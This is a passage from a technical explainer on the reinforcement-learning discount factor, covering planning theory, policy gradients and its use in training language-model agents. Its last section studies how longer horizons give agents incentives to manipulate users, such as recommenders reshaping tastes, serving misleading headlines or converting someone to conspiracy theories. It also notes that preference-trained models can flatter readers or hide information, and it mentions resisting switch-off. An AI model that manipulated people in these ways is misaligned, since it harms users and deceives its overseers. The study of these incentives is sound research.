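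r + γ(1 − ε) · Σ T(s′)V(s′) + γεc.

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it acts like a constant added to every reward, which doesn't change any ranking in a task that never ends. Removing it leaves ordinary planning with the discount factor (1 − ε)γ. Planning with a lower γ therefore gives the same optimal policy as planning with the intended γ and these random jumps. If the intended γ is 0.99 and the planning γ is 0.9, ε is 1/11, or about 9%.

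Statisticians would call the jump distribution a prior. A typical prior counts as a fixed number of imaginary observations, so real data gradually outweigh it. With a lower γ, the prior keeps the same 9% share everywhere, however much data there is.

| Real observations of an action | Imaginary observations implied by planning at 0.9 instead of 0.99 | Share of the estimate from this prior | Share from a fixed prior worth 10 observations |
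|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 1% |

An action the engineers have observed 1,000 times gets far more correction than it needs, while one they have observed ten times gets too little. The prior also assumes that every action in every state leads to the same places, which is badly wrong for a task such as swimming up or down a river.

Rathnam and colleagues propose a separate ε for each action in each state, chosen to minimise the expected squared error in the action's estimated transition probabilities. The formula is ε = K/(K + c), where c is now the number of observations and K is larger for more random transitions. For example, if there are ten states and an action leads to one of two with equal probability, K is 1.25, so ε is 0.2 after five observations and 0.012 after 100. If an action always leads to the same state, K is 0 and no correction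 is needed.

K depends on the true probabilities, so engineers have to estimate it from the same data. When each action has been observed only once, its outcome looks certain, so the estimated K is 0 and there is no correction, even though this is when data are scarcest. Rathnam and colleagues recognise that the estimate may be poor when data are scarce, and suggest averaging over many plausible sets of probabilities instead.

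They tested the idea on the random ten-state problems and two other small tasks. When every action had the same number of observations, lowering γ and using a fixed prior gave identical losses, as the theorem predicts. When the numbers differed only by chance, the fixed prior did better than a lower γ in all three tasks across a range of strengths. The separate ε also did better than a lower γ, and it came close to or improved on the fixed prior without any tuning. In the river task, a hand-made prior in which one action moves left and the other right did better than methods that assume the same distribution for both.

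Results from their most realistic test were more mixed. It used a simulator based on patients with a type of brain tumour, in which the agent decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. A lower γ and a fixed prior performed about equally well. The separate ε came close to the best result of either, which is useful mainly because a badly chosen strength for the other two could raise the loss considerably. The theorem covers only problems with discrete states, and a more accurate model doesn't guarantee a better policy.

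### Learning slows down and errors grow as γ nears 1

Even with unlimited data, a high γ makes values harder to learn. Many algorithms guess every state's value, then repeatedly update the guesses with the Bellman equation. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so the guesses converge. In the worst case, the error shrinks by exactly γ each round, just as a reward's weight does each step, so at γ = 0.99 it takes 229 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size. At γ = 1, the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink.

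Errors in the learning targets also accumulate. If a neural network makes every target too high by e, each target also includes the error in the next state's value, multiplied by γ. The estimates end up too high by e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ), which is 100e at γ = 0.99. Algorithms that learn from sampled returns have a similar problem with random variation, because a longer horizon adds more random rewards to each sample.

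In 2020, Tessler and Mannor measured the combined effect by training TD3, a deep-learning algorithm for continuous control, on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps and the score was the undiscounted total reward, so the intended γ was 1. Each figure in the table is the average of five training runs.

| Training γ | Ordinary TD3 | With reward tweaking |
|---|---|---|
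| 0.9 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |

Training directly on the intended objective gave less than half the score of training at γ = 0.99. Only the result at 1 is clearly worse than the one at 0.99. Tessler and Mannor describe performance as falling once γ exceeds 0.99, but the drop from 0.99 to 0.995 is well within the variation between runs. These results cover one task and one algorithm from 2020, and learning may well break down at a different γ with newer methods.

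Reward tweaking is their remedy for the poor results at the low values of γ in the table. A second network learns a substitute reward, so that if one stretch of experience has a higher undiscounted total of the original reward than another, it also has a higher discounted total of the substitute. In theory such a reward exists whenever γ is above 0, because dividing the reward at step t by γ^t cancels the discounting. At γ = 0.9, that would multiply the reward at step 100 by more than 37,000. The network instead learned from stretches of at most 100 steps and had to extrapolate to the rest. Reward tweaking raised the average at every γ up to 0.995, though results varied widely between runs at the lower values, and it did not reduce the instability at γ = 1.

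Samiei and colleagues found that γ = 1 can be a poor choice even without neural networks. Their agents kept a table of values for grid worlds of limited size and trained with ten discount factors, with effective horizons from 2 steps to infinity.

| Task | Step limit | Best effective horizons (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging: collect 40 scattered rewards | 5,000 | 16 and 32 |
| Goal reaching: find a goal and avoid lava | 2,500 | 32 to 512 |
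| Four rooms: reach a large reward before it disappears, then collect small ones | 6,250 | 128 |

The main score was the undiscounted return, yet the best horizons were much shorter than the episodes. In foraging, the best horizon doubled from 16 to 32 steps when the rewards were more spread out, and it also grew when there were fewer rewards. The evidence is thin because the task comparison used only five training runs per setting and the test of spread used ten. The range for goal reaching is also uncertain, since the paper later counts horizons as short as 8 steps among the good ones.

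Samiei and colleagues also trained an agent that learns values at all ten discount factors and how to weight them in each state. It scored close to the best single discount factor as the tasks changed. In the four-rooms task it always reached the large reward, but in five runs it gave most weight to discount factors that had done worse when used alone.

### Whether a discounted objective has a best policy

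This section has so far described lowering γ as a compromise between the intended objective and what an algorithm can learn. Naik and colleagues object to discounting itself, arguing that in a task that never ends, it doesn't define a best policy once the agent has to use function approximation. Function approximation replaces a table with an entry for every state with a compact formula, such as a neural network.

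An optimal policy has the highest value in every state. If the agent can represent every possible policy, one of them is always optimal. An agent that uses a compact formula can represent only some policies, and one of these may be better from some states while another is better from others.

Suppose a robot alternates between two depots, East and West, and has to treat them the same because its sensor can't distinguish them. Loading crates gives a reward of 3 at East and 0 at West, while loading sacks gives 0 at East and 2 at West. At γ = 0.5, the values are as follows.

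| Policy | Value from East | Value from West | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always crates | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Always sacks | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1 |

Crates are better from East and sacks are better from West, so neither policy is optimal from both starting points. Choosing at random doesn't help, because raising the share of crates always increases the value from East and lowers the value from West.

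A best policy exists again if each policy is scored by a single number, either its value from the state where the robot starts or its average value over possible starting states. Naik and colleagues accept this but say the number measures the wrong thing. If the robot starts at West, sacks score higher because the early steps decide the comparison, although crates earn 50% more per step for as long as the robot runs. In a long-running task, the agent may never return to its starting state.

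Whether this defeats the reply depends on why the objective contains γ. If γ is the robot's actual probability of surviving each step, the early steps should count for more because the robot may break down before the later ones. Suppose each robot that breaks down is replaced by a new one at the starting state. On average, each robot lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps and collects a total reward equal to the discounted return from the starting state. The fleet's average reward per step is therefore (1 − γ) times that return, so maximising one maximises the other. But if the engineers chose γ only to make learning easier, this reason for giving the early steps more weight doesn't apply, and Naik and colleagues' case is strong.

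They also consider weighting each state's value by how often the policy visits that state. The robot spends half its time at each depot, which gives crates (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and sacks (1.33 + 2.67)/2 = 2. These are the average rewards, 1.5 and 1, multiplied by the effective horizon of 2. The same relation holds for every γ below 1, so with this weighting γ no longer affects which policy is best. However, standard algorithms such as Q-learning pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state rather than maximising this weighted average, so their choices still depend on γ.

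### Learning the average reward directly

Naik and colleagues prefer to drop γ and maximise the average reward. In the usual form of this approach, the agent keeps a running estimate of its average reward, r̄, and subtracts it from each reward before learning from it. The target for a state's value is then r − r̄ + V(s′).

For the delivery robot on the right round, r̄ is 1. The adjusted rewards on the right are −1 and +1, which add up to 0. One trip to the left gives 0 and −1, which add up to −1. The agent therefore stays on the right, and it would do so however long the larger reward was delayed, as long as both rounds still took the same time.

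In 1993, Schwartz proposed the first reinforcement-learning algorithm for maximizing average reward. Naik and colleagues also point to RVI Q-learning, a 2001 method similar to Q-learning that has been proven to converge, and to policy-gradient methods, for which the average reward has a convenient formula.

Using average reward also has problems. Without γ, each round of updates no longer shrinks the error by a fixed factor, and Dewanto and Gallagher note that the basic version of repeated Bellman updates may not converge. They also explain that an average-reward algorithm has to know or assume something about the structure of the environment. For example, if a robot can lock itself permanently into either of two warehouses, the same policy can have different average rewards from different starting states, so a single r̄ is not enough. Two policies can then each have the higher average from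 some states, which is the same problem Naik and colleagues raise with discounting.

Dewanto and Gallagher cite a more recent result, by Jin and Sidford (2021), that an accurate enough solution to a discounted problem is also nearly optimal for the average reward. The required γ depends on the desired accuracy and, like the Blackwell threshold, on the environment.

### The discount term that policy-gradient code leaves out

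In much of deep reinforcement learning, the algorithm follows neither criterion exactly. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that should increase the return. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, that direction is the expected value of

Σ γ^t · q(s_t, a_t) · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t).

Here q is the discounted value of taking action a_t in state s_t, and the last factor is the change in parameters that makes the action more likely. The discount factor appears both inside q and as the weight γ^t, which makes later decisions count less. Common implementations omit the weight γ^t but still discount inside q.

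If the policy has separate parameters for each state, the missing weight affects only how fast it improves in each one. If states share parameters, the missing weight can change which policy is learned. For the robot that can't tell East from West, choosing crates gains 3 at East but loses 2 at West. When it starts from West with γ = 0.5, the correct weights make the loss 2 and the gain 1.5 over the first two steps, so sacks are better. Every later pair of steps gives the same result on a smaller scale. Without the weights, the gain of 3 exceeds the loss of 2, so the code moves the policy towards crates even though its stated objective favours sacks.

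In this case the common code happens to maximise the average reward, but in general it doesn't. For the original delivery robot at γ = 0.4, the value q is higher on the left, so the code learns to go left although the right round has twice the average reward. Dewanto and Gallagher explain the difference with a formula: the gradient of the average reward equals the common update plus a second term for how the policy changes the share of time spent in each state. Algorithms usually leave this term out because it is hard to calculate. The omission matters for the robot that chooses between rounds, but not for the one that alternates between depots, because that robot's choices never affect where it goes next.

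In 2020, Nota and Thomas proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the common update is not the gradient of any function. They also constructed an example in which it leads to the worst possible policy by both discounted and undiscounted measures.

Putting the weight γ^t back corrects the update for the discounted objective. But at γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 would then have a weight of 0.007, so the agent would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. If an engineer wants to maximize the undiscounted total, the correction would make the training objective consistent but move it further from the intended one.

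## Discounting and horizons in the training of language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a long answer can run to thousands of tokens. The effect of a given γ depends on the length of a step, which can range from one token to a whole conversation.

### Tokens, turns and whole conversations

Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) describe three ways to define an action in *GEM*, a software library for training language-model agents. The first treats every token as an action, which makes episodes very long. The second treats a whole response as one action, so a maths question with one answer is a one-step episode, and an agent that calls a search engine or runs code takes one step per turn. The third treats the entire interaction, with all its turns and tool calls, as a single action.

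The table gives the weight of a reward that comes after ten turns of 500 tokens each.

| γ | Weight if each turn is a step (10 steps) | Weight if each token is a step (5,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | about 10⁻¹¹¹ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | about 10⁻²² |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.61 |

A discount factor γ of 0.999 per token compounds to 0.61 over a 500-token turn, which is severe discounting. Matching a γ of 0.95 per turn would require about 0.9999 per token.

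As with the lifts, such conversions are not exact if the steps vary in length. An agent discounted per turn can gain by fitting more into each turn, while one discounted per token gains by writing less, regardless of how many turns it takes.

### Why many recipes set γ to 1

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely explore other values. Often the only reward comes at the end of a response, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With γ = 1, a correct answer then earns 1 regardless of the response's length, and the expected return is the model's accuracy. Every response ends, so the return is finite without discounting.

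Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, also leads researchers towards γ = 1. It samples several responses to the same question, compares each one's reward with the group's average, and gives every token in a response the same credit. To use GRPO on tasks with many turns, researchers often treat the whole interaction as one action. Liu and colleagues point out that this effectively fixes γ at 1 and removes any incentive to finish sooner.

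Setting γ to 1 is also less risky here than it was for the hopping robot, whose training broke down at that value. GRPO doesn't learn a value function, so errors in value estimates can't build up from one step to the next.

### Discounting the reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which costs time and computing power. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use γ to shorten it. The return for a response is

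R = γ^K · r_correct + r_format,

where K is the number of tokens in the reasoning section, r_correct is 1 or 0, and r_format rewards putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The discount applies only to the reward for correctness, and the tokens of the final answer don't count towards K. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out the tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

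A wrong answer receives no correctness reward at any length, so the discount directly favors shorter answers only when they are correct. By contrast, a fixed penalty per token would also give a short wrong answer a higher reward than a long wrong one.

Ayoub and colleagues argue that such a discount needn't reduce accuracy. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful responses take L steps on average. For γ close to 1, its discounted return is approximately

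p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

As γ approaches 1, the term with L vanishes, so a policy with a higher p eventually beats one with a lower p, however short the less accurate policy's responses are. Between policies with the same p, the one with the smaller L is better. A Blackwell-optimal policy (one that stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1) is therefore the shortest of the most accurate policies.

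When the discount factor is further from 1, the same objective can favour a quick answer that is less often right. For example, a model might have three ways of answering a set of questions, each using a fixed number of reasoning tokens.

| γ per token | 90% right, 500 tokens | 90% right, 400 tokens | 80% right, 200 tokens | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.800 | tie at 90% right |
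| 0.9999 | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.784 | 400 tokens |
| 0.9995 | 0.701 | 0.737 | 0.724 | 400 tokens |
| 0.999 | 0.546 | 0.603 | 0.655 | 200 tokens |

The optimal policy switches at γ = 0.9994. Below that value, it gives up ten points of accuracy to save 200 tokens. In general, K extra tokens are worth writing only if they multiply the chance of a correct answer by more than 1/γ^K. For 1,000 extra tokens, that factor is 1.1 at γ = 0.9999 and 2.7 at γ = 0.999. If the model already gets a question right half the time, the 1,000 tokens are not worth writing at γ = 0.999, because they can at most double its chance of a correct answer.

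The theorem guarantees that a safe γ exists for any finite set of questions and policies, but it doesn't give a usable value. Ayoub and colleagues derive a bound with the root-separation method that Grand-Clément and Petrik used. That method already required a γ extremely close to 1 for five states, and here there are far more, because each possible sequence of tokens is a state. In practice, they lower γ from 1 until training accuracy starts to fall below that of undiscounted training.

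They trained four models with GRPO. The table shows results for two of them, Qwen2.5 7B on the first two tests and Phi-4 on the rest.

| Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Mean length, γ = 1 | Mean length, discounted | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 | −22% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 | −22% |
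| AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 | −37% |
| AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 | −37% |
| Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 | −43% |
| Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 | −33% |

For the other two models, responses became 13% to 22% shorter with little change in accuracy, apart from a rise of 9.5 points on AMC 2023. The large gains are weak evidence that shorter reasoning is better, because these tests are small. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so Phi-4's gain there is between one and two questions.

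The matched accuracy is partly a result of how the researchers chose γ. They reported the discounted run with the shortest responses among those whose training accuracy was at least as high as the undiscounted run's. They also sampled more responses where needed so that discounted training used a comparable number of tokens. The results show that, for these models and tests, it is possible to find a γ that shortens responses with little loss of accuracy, but not that a γ picked in advance would do the same. When the researchers varied γ for a smaller model on GSM8K, the lower values reduced accuracy.

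### Discounting across attempts

When an agent works over several turns, γ sets how much credit an early turn gets for later rewards. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The model writes a kernel, sees the test results and tries again. A kernel scores 0 if it doesn't work, and 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation if it does.

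Baronio and colleagues rewarded each turn with a discounted combination of its own score and the scores of later turns, so that a failed attempt gets credit if it leads to a fast kernel two turns later. Giving every turn the best score of the whole sequence would reward turns regardless of what they contributed. They compared summing the scores with taking the maximum, using γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8.

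Over four turns, a cautious model might write a correct kernel at half the standard speed on each turn, scoring 0.8 every time. An ambitious model might fail at first and then improve, scoring 0, 0.8, 2 and 2.

| First turn's return | Cautious | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, γ = 0.4 | 1.30 | 0.77 |
| Sum, γ = 0.8 | 2.36 | 2.94 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Maximum, γ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.28 |

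Going by these numbers, γ = 0.8 is the better choice for getting fast kernels in the end. In the experiment, however, the sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns, although it was behind on the first turn. The maximum with γ = 0.8 did better with fewer turns.

This may be because the algorithm compares the returns of all turns on a task with one shared average. If a model writes equally good kernels on all four turns, the first turn's return is 2.95 times the last turn's at γ = 0.8, but only 1.62 times at γ = 0.4. At γ = 0.8, much of the difference between returns comes from a turn's position rather than its quality, which adds noise to learning. The comparison can't show whether this mattered, and because it covers only two values of γ, it can't show that 0.4 is the best.

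The final model, Kevin, was trained with the sum, γ = 0.4 and four turns per task. Its counterpart had the same starting point but was trained on single attempts, so its training ignored the effect on later turns. Each model outperformed the other in the setting closer to its own training. With 128 kernels per task, arranged as 16 sequences of eight turns, the best kernels averaged 1.10 times the standard speed for Kevin and 0.85 times for its counterpart. With 128 separate single attempts, the averages were 0.65 for Kevin and 0.70 for its counterpart. Leaving out later turns can also be a deliberate safety measure, which the next section covers.

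### When finishing early is and isn't the goal

Liu and colleagues tested γ in a game where the agent must guess a hidden number from 1 to 50 and is told after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. Halving the range with each guess finds the number in at most six guesses. A small model trained with γ = 0.9 per turn learned this strategy. In the example they give for γ = 0.999, the model used up its ten guesses and repeated some of them.

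If only finding the number brings a reward, halving the range is optimal at both values of γ, since no other strategy finds the number sooner on average. The lower γ still helps the agent learn this strategy, because it increases the relative benefit of finishing sooner. Finishing on turn 5 instead of turn 10 raises the return by 69% at γ = 0.9 but by only 0.5% at γ = 0.999, a difference that a learning algorithm can easily fail to detect.

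Discounting does harm when hard tasks need many turns. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out requests across simulated everyday applications, such as moving a wake-up alarm earlier and switching off the others. After every turn, the training code reruns the checks that define success and rewards the agent for any increase in the share of checks passed. The agent receives a further reward at the end if the task is complete. The table shows the share of test tasks completed with this method and with GiGPO, an earlier method whose default γ is 0.95 per turn. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

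| Model size (parameters) | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 75.3% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% | 57.0% | 74.4% |

Ma and colleagues call the cause a length tax. At γ = 0.95, an extra turn that changes nothing reduces the credit of every earlier turn by 5% of the discounted rewards still to come, even if the agent used the extra turn to look up something it needed. When all the sampled attempts at a task succeeded, the shortest had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of cases. That share fell to between 5% and 16% when the researchers recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1.

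The agents learned to take fewer turns. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 cut the 9-billion-parameter model's average on hard tasks from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate from 19.4% to 9.8%. On medium tasks, its success rate fell from 78.7% to 64.8%. On easy tasks, the smallest model was almost unaffected but the 9-billion-parameter model lost 6.6 percentage points, although Ma and colleagues describe easy tasks as almost unaffected in general.

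Competition between short and long successes explains only part of the loss. When the team discounted only the groups in which every attempt succeeded, the two larger models lost 4 to 5 points compared with no discounting. When it discounted all groups, they lost 10 and 14 points. More than half of the loss therefore came from also discounting groups that contained failures.

Other work on agents supports this, though less strongly. *Back to the Definition* (2026) varied γ from 0.8 to 0.99, and scores rose from 95.6 to 96.9 on a benchmark of household tasks in a text world and from 76.3 to 81.0 on one of online shopping. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) still discounts from turn to turn, so credit reflects the order of turns.

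A γ of 0.4 can work for kernels and 0.95 can be too low for applications because the rewards come at different times. Every kernel gets its own score, so even a very short-sighted objective provides a training signal at every turn. If the only reward came after 30 turns, γ = 0.4 would discount it to less than a hundred-billionth of its value at the first turn.

### Caps on tokens and turns

Training runs also cap the length of a model's responses. This cap is a finite horizon, and it can change the optimal policy even at γ = 1. Suppose a model can answer hard questions correctly 60% of the time with 3,000 tokens of reasoning, or 40% of the time with 1,000. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, the longer reasoning is better. With a cap of 2,048, the longer reasoning is cut off before the answer and scores 0, so the shorter reasoning becomes optimal. A cap lowers the reward only for responses that would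 exceed it, whereas a discount lowers the value of a correct answer with every token that precedes it.

| Work | Discount factor | Caps in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | below 1 per reasoning token, found by search | 786 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the data |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.9 per turn for games and search questions, 1 otherwise | 4,096 tokens per turn |
| Baronio and colleagues | 0.4 per turn | 4 turns; about 16,000 tokens per response, later 22,000 |
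| Ma and colleagues | 1 per turn | 50 turns; 2,048 tokens per turn |

These are research recipes for fairly small models, and they don't reveal what the largest developers use.

Several caps can apply at once, so the turn limit alone can overstate the horizon. Ma and colleagues allow 50 turns of up to 2,048 tokens each but cap the whole attempt at 28,672 to 32,768 tokens. An agent that used every token in each turn would reach the total cap after 14 to 16 turns, about half the average number that hard tasks took.

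Engineers also use caps to make agents finish quickly, which γ = 1 doesn't reward. Liu and colleagues note that earlier projects with GRPO tuned the maximum number of turns until the agent behaved efficiently. In other cases the cap mainly reflects memory and cost. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) allows up to five rounds of refinement and 1,536 tokens, which it describes as enough for a complete program. Baronio and colleagues raised their cap partway through training, when the model had begun attempting more sophisticated solutions and its responses were growing longer.

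If the cap is only a training convenience, scoring an unfinished answer as 0 treats a truncation as a failure. Bootstrapping from a value function would correct this, but GRPO doesn't have one. The designer has to raise the cap or accept that the model will learn to keep its answers within it.

### The objective and the estimator

Training recipes often list another number near γ, usually called λ. It belongs to generalised advantage estimation, a method for judging how much better an action was than the policy's average. The method uses a learned value function V and calculates a surprise at each step,

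δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t).

An action's advantage is then δ_t + γλδ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …. Both γ and λ shrink the later terms, but only γ appears in δ itself and in the return that V estimates. If V were exactly right, the later δ terms would average zero and λ would change only the amount of noise. Changing γ, however, would change V and could change which policy is optimal.

In practice V has errors, and λ determines how much the agent relies on it. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses 1/(1 − λ) as a rough measure of how far the later terms reach, which is five turns at λ = 0.8 per turn and twenty tokens at 0.95 per token. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 per token, a reward 5,000 tokens away still has full weight in the objective, but the first token gets credit for it almost entirely through V. If V is inaccurate, the agent may behave as though it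 were short-sighted, and γ can't be raised to correct this because it is already 1.

Estimating advantages turn by turn instead of token by token can improve learning without changing what the agent should do. In the same paper's search tasks, giving all tokens in a turn the same turn-level advantage beat the standard token-level calculation on all six measures. *Turn-PPO* (2025) also calculates advantages by turn, and cites other teams that found this usually works better on long tasks. When *Back to the Definition* varied λ from 0.5 to 0.95, scores went up and down with no clear trend, whereas the highest γ gave the best or equal best score on both benchmarks.

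GRPO can also magnify the effect of a discount, because it usually divides each response's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four correct responses use 100, 200, 300 and 400 reasoning tokens. At γ = 0.9999 their rewards run from 0.990 down to 0.961, and after the division their advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. At γ = 0.99999 the rewards differ by only a tenth as much, but the advantages are nearly the same. When every answer in a group is correct, the push towards brevity is therefore as strong as the push towards correctness in a mixed group, even though length changes the reward far less than correctness does. Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model whose policy changes too fast under discounting can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. They add a penalty for moving far from a recent copy of the model, which slows the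 change but doesn't remove the division.

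## How the horizon changes incentives to influence people and keep control

Some strategies increase an agent's reward only over many steps. These can include changing what people want and preventing anyone from switching the agent off. The discount factor and the horizon therefore affect whether the agent has an incentive to use them.

### A recommender that can change its user's tastes

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item per step, and its reward is a score for how engaged the user is. Items that suit the user's present tastes score 5. The recommender could instead show three items of another kind, which score only 2 each. By then the user has acquired a taste for them, and every later item of that kind scores 8. The two policies have the values

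serve present tastes: 5/(1 − γ)

change tastes: 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 8γ³/(1 − γ) = (2 + 6γ³)/(1 − γ).

Changing the user's tastes gives the agent a higher return when γ³ is above ½, which means γ must be above 0.794. Without discounting, it gives a higher return on any horizon of seven steps or more. If the change took 30 low-scoring items instead of three, γ would have to be above 0.977, which is still below the common training value of 0.99.

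A short horizon creates a different incentive, to mislead the user. Suppose the recommender can also show a misleading headline, which scores 8 once. The user then trusts the service less, and every later item scores 4. This policy has a value of 8 + 4γ/(1 − γ), which is higher than the value of serving present tastes when γ is below 0.75.

| γ | Serve present tastes | Misleading headline | Change tastes | Optimal policy |
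|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 12 | 5.5 | headline |
| 0.77 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 20.6 | serve present tastes |
| 0.9 | 50 | 44 | 63.7 | change tastes |
| 0.99 | 500 | 404 | 782 | change tastes |

Serving present tastes is optimal only when γ is between 0.75 and 0.794. If the loss of trust reduced the reward by half a point per step instead of a whole point, the headline would yield a higher return than serving present tastes at every γ below 0.857. No discount factor would then make serving present tastes optimal, so the designer would have to change the reward.

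The user gives the high scores for changing tastes after their tastes have changed. If their original tastes determined every score, the new items would always score 2, and changing tastes would be worse at every γ.

### Rewards that depend on a person the agent can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP so that the agent's actions can change a person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an event depends on that state, so the designer has to decide which version of the person should evaluate outcomes.

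In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure has a reward of −100 because Bob doesn't want it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure has a reward of 100. Exposing him at every step gives a total reward of 0 after two steps and 100 after three. If doing nothing has a reward of 0, influencing Bob is therefore optimal on any horizon longer than two steps. With discounting and no end date, it is optimal when γ is above ½. The objective in this example scores each step by what Bob wants at the time, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly maximise it.

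Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes the incentive to convert him, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the optimal policy is to keep him one, even if he would otherwise change his mind. The system may also have to change someone to satisfy their original wish. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. The optimal policy under his initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate that life at −10 per step.

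Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system influences a person by comparing how the person's reward function develops with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the reward function develop differently than it would have without the system's actions.

Real-time reward provably creates an incentive to influence the person when the horizon is long enough, in a fairly simple class of problems. In these problems, the person has two possible reward functions, transitions are deterministic, and a particular action permanently switches the person from one reward function to the other. If the average reward per step available after the switch is higher than the best available without it, influence is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon, because the reward lost in reaching the switch is fixed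 while the gain grows with every later step. In the recommender example, showing the three low-scoring items loses 9 reward in total and the gain is 3 per step, so the agent makes up the loss after three more steps.

The theorem doesn't mean that the shortest horizon is safest. Carroll and colleagues describe three effects of changing the horizon, and one form of influence may show any combination of them:

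- A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since an agent can't learn a plan of N steps in training if its horizon is shorter than N.
- It leaves more time for the later gains to repay the initial cost.
- It can also bring the later harm into the objective, and so discourage influence that pays only at first.

The last effect explains why the misleading headline stops being optimal at a higher γ. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually reduces the reward. If users kept clicking while becoming more anxious or misinformed, the agent would have no incentive to stop showing misleading headlines, whatever the value of γ.

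An agent with a one-step horizon can still gain from manipulating a person if that person gives the score after the influence has worked. Scoring the whole episode by Bob's final state, for example, makes converting him optimal on a one-step horizon. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training language models on human preferences, where people compare responses after reading them. Within a single response, a model can raise its score by flattering the reader or hiding information.

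They compare eight objectives and find that each either favours unwanted influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal policy. One of the cautious objectives requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction by the standards of every version of the person. The Bob who hates conspiracy theories and the Bob who loves them disagree about every exposure to them, so only doing nothing qualifies.

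### How an outer training loop can restore a longer horizon

Setting γ = 0 removes later rewards from the agent's own objective, but another part of the training process may still respond to them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built simple tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in the data it will later receive, as when a recommender changes its users. Krueger et al. call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner would not learn it, even with unlimited capacity and training.

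One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting adds 1 to the present reward, and having cooperated on the previous step adds 2. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 2 per step, while one that always defects gets 1. Cooperating gives up 1 now to gain 2 on the next step, so it is worthwhile only when γ is above ½. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect. If it cooperated, it would do no harm in this game, but its choice would show that training had favoured an action for its later effects.

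Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary learning algorithms passed the tests, but adding population-based training could make them fail often. This method trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With the payoffs above, a learner that happens to cooperate gets twice as much reward as one that defects, so the outer loop copies its parameters. Each learner's own updates still favour defection, but the outer loop selects learners by their reward over many steps. Q-learning also sometimes failed, even though the agent was meant to maximise only the present reward.

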